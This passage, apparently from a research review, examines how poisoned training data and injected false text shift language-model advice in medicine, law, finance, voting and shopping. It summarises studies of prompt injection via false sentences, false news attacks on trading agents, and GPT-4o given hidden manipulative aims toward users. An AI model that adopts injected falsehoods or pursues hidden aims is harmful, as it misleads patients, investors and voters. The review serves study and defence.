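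The weights that fine-tuning added were larger in the models trained on bad advice. Shrinking the largest ones reduced the X-ray attack's success rate from 100% to 72% but helped less with the recommendations that were easiest to corrupt. A hospital would also need a version fine-tuned on clean data to know what size is normal.

### One false sentence in the question

Many medical systems retrieve documents before they answer. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for these systems, tampered text is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The largest test of how much one false statement can affect a model's answers is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and, for each wrong answer, a false but plausible sentence that supports it. Zhou, Zou and colleagues use the term "epistemic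 resilience" for a model's ability to keep its correct answer despite such a sentence.

Across 11 model configurations, accuracy averaged 71.1% on the plain questions and 38.0% when one false sentence was added. With that sentence, models missed 51.5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and in most of these cases they chose the answer the sentence supported. When the prompt included a true sentence for the right answer and a false one for each wrong answer, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the plain questions. A system that retrieves several independent documents may therefore be much safer than one that retrieves a single page, if at least one of the documents is right.

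Models abandoned 18.5% of their correct answers when the false claim came from the patient, 65.2% when the prompt simply stated it, and 69.5% when it appeared to come from a guideline or other official document. An official source therefore raised the rate by only about four percentage points over a plain statement. The models mostly discounted what patients said about themselves. This is reassuring when a patient has misdiagnosed himself, but not when he pastes in text from a website.

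False exceptions to a rule (64.1%) and false thresholds or reference values (60.9%) were far more harmful than irrelevant but striking details (20.9%). This is consistent with advice that depends on whether an estimate exceeds a threshold. If the model's estimate for the 70-year-old man is just above the threshold for a kidney test, a false guideline that raises the threshold above that estimate would reverse the advice without changing the model's beliefs about him.

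Models with high exam scores still lost many of their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning had the best score on the plain questions, 83.5%, but lost 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resilient but made both Gemini models less resilient. The smaller Gemini model, 3.1 Flash-Lite, went from losing 37.5% of its correct answers to losing 54.0%.

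A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 answers from three strong models. They judged that 38.2% were wrong, had absorbed the false claim and could cause serious harm. Of the reviewed answers, 84% were wrong, far more than the benchmark's overall results would predict, so the 38.2% figure does not estimate how often misled models endanger patients. A little under half of the wrong answers could cause serious harm.

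The panel also checked whether the original answers were still right after the false sentence had been added. In about one case in six, reviewers did not confirm that they were. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable responses to the new information.

Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions, some of them about how to manage a patient's condition. In one, a false threshold presented as official changed a model's choice of treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer. A multiple-choice test can't come closer than this to showing that a changed belief carries over into advice. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with open-ended requests for advice, where a model could also mention the doubtful claim, ask about it or suggest a second opinion.

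Two defences reduced the share of lost answers. Warning the model that the added text might be false lowered it by 10 to 14 percentage points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web lowered it from 81.5% to 16.1% on the hardest questions, but the share for the smaller Flash-Lite was still 40.7% with search. Search works only if the model can identify the more reliable of two conflicting sources.

### When a new guideline doesn't carry over

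When a change in a medical model's beliefs is a correction, the danger is that it won't carry over into the model's advice. If a US panel one day recommends kidney tests for people over 60, a model might state the new guideline when asked but still advise a 70-year-old man based on the old one.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this with exam questions that three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) had answered wrongly. They edited the right answer into each model, then asked it the original question, a question that applied the same fact to a new clinical case, and unrelated questions that it had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the percentage of questions from Indian medical entrance exams that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

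| Method | Original question | New clinical case | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |

The zeros come from the way the researchers chose the questions, and they make the edits look more effective than they were. These exam questions have four possible answers. If the new cases do too, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a model that only dropped its old wrong answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did no better than such guessing on the new cases, so their edits may have unsettled the old answer without teaching the model the new fact. The smallest model's results support this. After fine-tuning, it was right on 33.7% of new cases but only 14.4%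 of the questions it had just been trained on.

The average score rose by 6 to 11%, depending on the model, when the researchers edited in an explanation instead of the bare answer. Each model wrote its own explanations based on a reference text. Slocum and colleagues' documents, which taught models to use a false claim in other tasks, also gave reasons and consequences. The same approach should help a correction carry over to other tasks.

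Medical knowledge changes so often that a model would need many edits. After 50 edits with MEMIT, both Llama models produced gibberish and scored zero on an arithmetic test. AlphaEdit preserved general abilities much better, but after 100 edits it still lowered scores on other medical questions by 9 to 28%.

Adding a new medical guideline to the prompt is probably safer than changing the model's weights, because the clinic can see which version the model is using and replace it when it expires. But a model that readily follows a new guideline will also readily follow a forged one, and a general warning to distrust the context could make it reject a genuine update. Zhou and colleagues tested their warning only against misleading text. A fuller test would also count how many true corrections the warned model ignores.

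### What models recommend for mental health

Detecting a change in a model's advice requires a record of its earlier advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded what 41 models recommend for 19 mental-health cases, from depression and insomnia to grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. They wrote three versions of each case, as if from a clinician, a relative and the patient. Each version ended with an open request for a recommendation or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They gave each prompt to each model three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

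These are recommendations in free text. There is no answer key, because experts often disagree about such cases. Instead, the researchers had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases. The lists included discredited treatments, such as lobotomy, and the option of no treatment. A rating is a kind of stated belief about how suitable a treatment is, so the researchers can compare a model's ratings with its recommendations.

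The models' recommendations largely agreed with their ratings of the treatments. But when the question named a type of treatment, such as medication, models more often recommended options that they had rated below zero as a first choice, usually with conditions attached. A patient who asks "are there any meds you would recommend?" may get the name of a drug that the model rates as unsuitable and would not have mentioned in answer to an open question. This can happen without any change in the model's beliefs. Similarly, restrictive instructions can stop a model from correcting an error that it would otherwise point out.

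Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion and gave relatives and patients simpler, more cautious advice. The person's role may not be the only cause. The clinician's message names the diagnosis and is written in the clipped style of a medical chart, while the patient's describes symptoms and contains spelling mistakes, so a model could be reacting to the missing diagnosis or the style. Adding the diagnosis to the patient's message would help separate these explanations.

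The study didn't change any model's beliefs, so it can't show by itself whether such changes carry over into advice, but it can serve as a baseline. If a later version of a model starts recommending a drug that it rarely named before, researchers could collect new ratings to check whether its view of the drug has also changed. The researchers could fix the exact version of only five of the 41 models, and developers can update some of the others without notice. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's advice on depression shifted even though its weights and the prompt stayed the same, so a difference between two audits doesn't prove that the model was retrained.

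### Who acts on the advice

A model's false belief harms a patient only if someone acts on the advice. Suppose the belief causes the model to stop recommending a test to 70 of 1,000 patients who need one. If their doctors order the test anyway in half of those cases, 35 patients go untested. The number could be close to 70 if the patients are at home asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor, because nobody else may consider the test.

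A trial can show how much a language model helps doctors without showing how often they follow its wrong advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Artsi and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model were not significantly more accurate or faster, although the model on its own was right about 90% of the time. Artsi and colleagues see signs of over-reliance, because doctors who saw the model's suggestions tended to settle on shorter lists of possible diagnoses. But doctors who simply copied the model would have scored close to 90%, so they must often have passed over correct suggestions, though they might still follow wrong ones. Measuring that would take a trial that gives some doctors deliberately wrong suggestions and compares their decisions with those of doctors given no suggestions.

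A clinic may also have checks that don't depend on the doctor's attention, such as drug-interaction software. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison in which standard software flagged 280 relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists and GPT-4 flagged 80. Such software might well catch a dangerous combination that a corrupted model had recommended, but it wouldn't detect that the model had failed to recommend a vaccine or a kidney test. False beliefs that lead a model to leave something out are therefore likely to get past a clinic's checks more often than those that lead it to add something.

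The rules for medical devices also assume that a professional is present. For example, the US exempts some decision-support software partly on the condition that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, which a patient at home can seldom do. Artsi and colleagues (2025) report that tools offering diagnoses or treatments may count as medical devices in both the United States and Europe, but that neither has clear standards for validating such models, auditing them or monitoring them in use. It is also unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is liable for a harmful recommendation. Monitoring is the most important of these safeguards for belief shifts, since a model that passed every test before an update may fail them afterwards. The World Health Organization recommends continuous monitoring, incident reporting and a way to withdraw a model.

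A chatbot can partly make up for the lack of a doctor checking its answers by telling the patient to see one. Wu and colleagues' models gave this advice less often after training, even when they were trained on neutral, everyday reactions. A patient who gets a wrong answer from such a model is also less likely to be sent to someone who would notice the error. The advice to seek help is therefore worth testing separately whenever a developer retrains a model.

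## Financial, political, legal and consumer advice, and how the domains compare

A doctor either orders a kidney test or doesn't, but a financial adviser often recommends a quantity, such as how much of a client's savings to put into shares. A textbook rule from the economist Robert Merton gives that share as

share = *m* / (*g* × *v*),

where *m* is how much more per year the adviser expects shares to earn than safe assets, *v* is the variance of their returns, and *g* is how strongly the client dislikes risk. With *m* = 0.04, *v* = 0.04 and *g* = 2, the share is 50%. If a false belief raises *m* to 0.05, it becomes 62.5%. In the kidney case, a small belief shift changes the advice only for patients near the threshold. Here it changes the advice for every client, and a test that only asked whether the model recommends shares would miss it.

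The client's attitude to risk has an effect of similar size. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that changing only the answer to a question about risk in the profiles of 800 households changed the recommended share by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Because the models were responding to the client rather than a new belief about the market, an auditor looking for a belief shift has to keep the client's answers fixed. Otherwise, an ordinary difference between clients could hide the shift.

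### When the evidence is evenly split

A model's existing view of a company can decide its advice when the evidence doesn't. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested this with 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index for five years. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent reasons to buy and to sell each share, with every reason predicting a 5% rise or a 5% fall. Six other models read equal numbers of both and had to choose between buying and selling, ten times per share. The score for each share was

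|number of "buy" choices − number of "sell" choices| / 10.

Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 across industries, so it nearly always made the same choice about a given share. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48. A model that chose by coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses seldom split evenly, so GPT-4.1 was closer to indifference than its scores suggest.

The score does not distinguish buying from selling, so a model that always sold technology shares would score the same as one that always bought them. Most models chose more consistently when the company was large, but this does not show that they prefer large companies, as the paper concludes. Lee and colleagues suggest that models form firmer views of large companies because more has been written about them, which is consistent with the scores whether those views favor buying or selling.

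The researchers then strengthened the evidence against the models' preferences. When all the evidence opposed a preference, the models almost always reversed their choice. They reversed it much less often when some evidence supported the preference, even if most opposed it. Some of this may be reasonable, since three opposing reasons and two equally good supporting ones leave a net advantage of one, which a firm prior view can outweigh. In another test, each side had the same number of reasons, but the opposing reasons predicted a price change of 15% and the supporting ones only 5%. Most models still reversed their choice less than 60% of the time, which is harder to justify.

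The preferences also affected the models' confidence. Lee and colleagues found that when the evidence was balanced, DeepSeek-V3, which had strong preferences, gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, while GPT-4.1 gave the two answers more similar probabilities. A client could easily take DeepSeek-V3's confidence as a sign of good evidence, when the model's prior view had determined the answer.

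None of this work changed a model's beliefs, so it is evidence that prior views affect advice, but not that changes in those views carry over into advice. The same is true of *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), which found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares. But if prior views decide close cases, training that changes a model's view of a company should affect its advice most clearly in those cases. A developer would also need to know the model's old preferences to avoid mistaking an existing bias for an effect of an update.

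### One false rating in a long report

Text in the prompt can change investment advice directly. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, each about 4,000 tokens long, whose first sentence rates a share as bullish, neutral or bearish. They gave models the original report, the report without that sentence, or the report with a false rating in its place, and then asked the models for their own rating.

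GPT-5 gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases. Without the false sentence, it disagreed with the analyst in 13% to 15% of cases, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses, so it might have reached some of the false ratings by itself. The false sentence therefore accounts for at least 18 of the 33.5 percentage points.

Other models ranged from 11.5% for Gemma 7B to 60.4% for Mistral 7B. Gemma's ordinary disagreement with analysts could account for its entire figure. The paper's text gives an average of about 30%, but the figures in its table average 38%. Model size did not reliably predict resistance.

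A rating is both a forecast and a recommendation, so the test can't show whether a model changed its belief or deferred to the analyst. Asking each model separately for the probability that the share will do well would help distinguish the two.

Losses may not reveal the problem either. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with how the shares later performed, counting 30% of the shares as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. The analysts and most models that saw their real ratings were right about 33% of the time. Rating every share neutral would have been right 40% of the time. When honest ratings do no better than guessing, a client can't tell from a few bad results that something false has influenced the advice.

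### Agents that trade on their own

A trading agent is a model that buys and sells without human approval. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) covers roughly 10,000 decisions by such agents. One type of attack used false market indicators, and it succeeded in 91% of cases when the agent was about to hold its position but in only 12% when it was about to buy. An agent about to hold may be nearer the threshold for trading, which would explain the difference, but the two situations could differ in other ways. Success rates also ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the share. Lee and colleagues found that models hold firmer views of some companies than of others, which may explain this variation.

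These errors are harder to stop when an agent acts quickly. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's account misled financial markets. *Fake News, Real Crashes* points out that a supervised trading desk had three minutes to flag the tweet, whereas an agent can act almost at once. The paper also cites an earlier review of 15 academic schemes, which found none that both checked the origin of a news item and compared it with other outlets' reports.

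False news can also influence an agent's decisions without visibly hurting its performance. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated false stories hurt the performance of an agent that adapts its strategy. The stories also influenced the decisions of an agent with a more fixed procedure, but its returns stayed stable, so it would have seemed resistant to anyone who looked only at returns.

### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

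Whether bad advice does harm depends partly on how it affects the person who receives it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,035 conversations, released as the PUPPET dataset. Each participant chose an everyday question about education or work, money, digital privacy, health, or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. For example, people who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

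GPT-4o had a hidden aim in four of the six versions of the experiment. Some aims, such as selling something, collecting data or making the user dependent on the chatbot, were harmful and served the system's owner. Others were meant to benefit the user. Three of the six versions used the participant's personal details, and the other three gave generic advice.

Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. This average doesn't measure manipulation, because it includes conversations with no hidden aim, and some ratings would have changed if people had answered twice without any conversation. The median change was close to zero, and the reported effect size implies a net movement of only about 3 points.

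Harmful aims doubled the odds that a person's belief would move in the harmful direction, which is less than doubling the probability. If 40 of every 100 people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds raises the number to about 57. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced almost the same average movement, 15.8 points.

Signs of manipulation in the conversations poorly predicted which ones had changed people's minds. Of the automated measures that Shen and colleagues took from earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at 0.14. Language models asked to predict the change did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. They were also given each person's starting rating, which may have helped, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up.

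PUPPET measures changes in people's beliefs, not the model's. GPT-4o was following instructions, whereas a model that had learned something false about risky investments would have no hidden aim to detect. The ratings don't show what people did next or whether their new views lasted. The researchers also avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, and their main figures combine all five subjects, so we can't tell from those figures in which subject people are easiest to mislead.

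Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that came closer to measuring decisions. People who talked to a model with hidden manipulative aims moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional choices, and the effect was nearly as large when the model had only those aims as when it also had explicit manipulation techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to measure belief and commitment separately. Participants first say how they would divide a sum such as $1,000 between fictional funds to earn the most over five years. Later, they can choose whether to consult a professional about applying their strategy to their own money.

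Shopping advice may be especially easy to change, because many products are nearly equal and a slight preference is enough to decide between them. The experiments with printers and aircraft makers show that training on one-sided text can create such a preference, though it doesn't always last. But choosing between two named products or companies is simpler than advising a person with a budget and specific needs.

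### Votes and foreign policy

Political advice depends on both values and facts, and a model can be wrong about the facts without having any political slant. Suppose a voter agrees with Party A on 16 of 30 issues and with Party B on 15. If a model has false beliefs about A's position on two of the 16, it will count only 14 agreements with A and recommend B.

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers in 2025, using invented voters whose views matched particular parties. It found that the chatbots recommended two parties far more often than those views justified. In a benchmark of foreign policy decisions from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, models differed in how readily they recommended escalation. Both tests are evidence of bias in existing models, but neither changes a model's belief and then measures its advice, so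 they can't show whether such a change carries over.

Geng and colleagues came closer to that with their political texts, some of which strongly shifted Grok 4's choices. But the choices they tested, such as whether to admit someone at a border, only loosely resemble telling a user how to vote.

Changing someone's political opinion isn't always harmful. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models moved people's opinions in the same direction as organised public deliberation does. The greater concern is that one model gives similar advice to very many people, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel out than those of human advisers. If 500,000 voters consult a model and its false belief changes 2% of their votes, 10,000 votes change, possibly all in favour of the same party.

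Foreign-policy advice reaches far fewer people, and officials normally have other sources and colleagues who can challenge it. Their review should catch many errors, but it may fail when time is short or several agencies use the same model, and a single missed error could contribute to a war.

### Legal deadlines

The law contains many exact thresholds. Suppose a person has two years to bring a claim after an injury, but a model believes the limit is three. It will advise someone injured 30 months ago that she can still sue, and she may waste time and money trying. Someone injured six months ago could lose more. The model will advise her that she has two and a half years left, and if she waits for two of them, she will lose a valid claim, perhaps before she discovers the error.

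A statement can also be true in one country and false in another, or true only for injuries before a certain date. A direct question about the time limit therefore has to specify the place and date. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model will apply the right rule when a client doesn't say where the accident happened.

Time limits on lawsuits would suit an experiment like Tian and Rizoiu's. Researchers could train one model on false limits and a matched control on true ones, then ask both whether invented clients can still sue. Each case would have a clear right answer, and cases that fall between the true and false limits would show whether the false belief had carried over into advice. Without such a result, researchers can only infer from other subjects how easily false legal beliefs spread into advice.

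### Easy to mislead, or dangerous to mislead

A model may be easiest to mislead about one subject but do more harm when misled about another. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with fabricated evidence, GPT-5's belief in the subtlest false claims rose from 1.67 to 3.21 out of 5 in health and from 2.17 to 4.08 in sports. GPT-5 was more sceptical about health both before and after the experiment, but the relative increases were almost the same, at 92% for health and 88% for sports.

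Warnings placed before the evidence also worked better in health than in sports. GPT-4.1's warnings reduced GPT-5's belief to 2.07 in health, removing about three quarters of the increase, and to 3.00 in sports, removing a little over half. The researchers think safety training penalises health misinformation more heavily, but they didn't test this. The health claims may instead have contradicted more of what the model had learned.

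A false belief about a football match rarely injures anyone, so the subject with the larger shift is also the less dangerous one. A rough way to combine the two questions is

average harm = chance that the advice changes × chance that the person follows it × harm if they do.

Suppose everyone follows the advice. A false belief about printers that changes 20% of recommendations and costs each affected buyer $10 does an average of $2 of harm per conversation. A false belief about pensions that changes only one recommendation in 1,000 but costs each affected person $50,000 does an average of $50 of harm.

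### Comparing the domains

The table compares the domains on five points that together determine exposure, which is how likely a belief shift is to change advice and do harm before anyone notices. The rows run from most to least exposed. This ranking is a judgment from incomplete evidence, since the studies used different models and measures and the entries for law are based only on reasoning.

| Domain | How easily the belief shifts | Cases near a threshold | How soon errors show | Expert check | Harm, and whether it can be undone |
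|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | More resistant than sports, but one false sentence often changes exam answers | Common for tests and treatments | Days to years; a missed test may go unnoticed | Usual in a clinic, rare at home | Injury or death; often permanent |
| Law | Probably easily where rules are obscure or have changed | Common where deadlines or exact limits apply | Often only when someone files a claim or a dispute arises | Usual with a lawyer, absent for people acting alone | Loss of rights, money or liberty; sometimes permanent |
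| Finance | Varies widely between models and companies | Common for buying and selling; no threshold when advice is a percentage | Prices change daily, but chance can hide errors for years | Varies; some trading agents have none | Loss of savings; sometimes recoverable |
| Voting | Texts can shift some models' political answers strongly | Common when parties are close | A wrong party position is easy to check, but few people may look | Rare | Small for one voter, large if many get the same advice; lasts until the next election |
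| Foreign policy | Existing biases differ between models | Probably few cases, but important ones | Hours to years | Usual | Possibly war; often permanent |
| Shopping | One-sided text can create brand preferences | Very common | Quickly for a faulty product, perhaps never for a slightly worse one | Rare, though reviews help | Usually small and refundable |

Medicine ranks first because many decisions depend on thresholds, the harm can be permanent, and people at home may have no one to check the advice. It also has the most direct evidence that false text changes a model's advice. Law ranks second for similar reasons, but the evidence is much weaker. Finance would rank higher if the comparison covered only agents that trade without supervision.

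Foreign policy is the hardest to rank. Its worst outcomes are worse than those of any other domain in the table, and it ranks low only because experts normally review the advice. If officials relied on a model without that review, foreign policy could belong at the top. Shopping ranks last, even though so many of its decisions are close, because most of its errors do little harm.

Whether an expert reviews the advice may matter more than its subject. Medical advice that a doctor checks against the full record is probably less exposed to the model's errors than a chatbot's legal advice to someone without a lawyer. But an expert helps only if she checks the point the model got wrong. If the model uses the wrong expected return on shares in Merton's rule, a financial adviser who reviews only the client's risk profile would miss the error.

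### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, helping judges apply the law and influencing how people vote, as well as many AI medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect against data poisoning.

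*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot may not count as high-risk even when people ask it about their symptoms, savings or legal rights.
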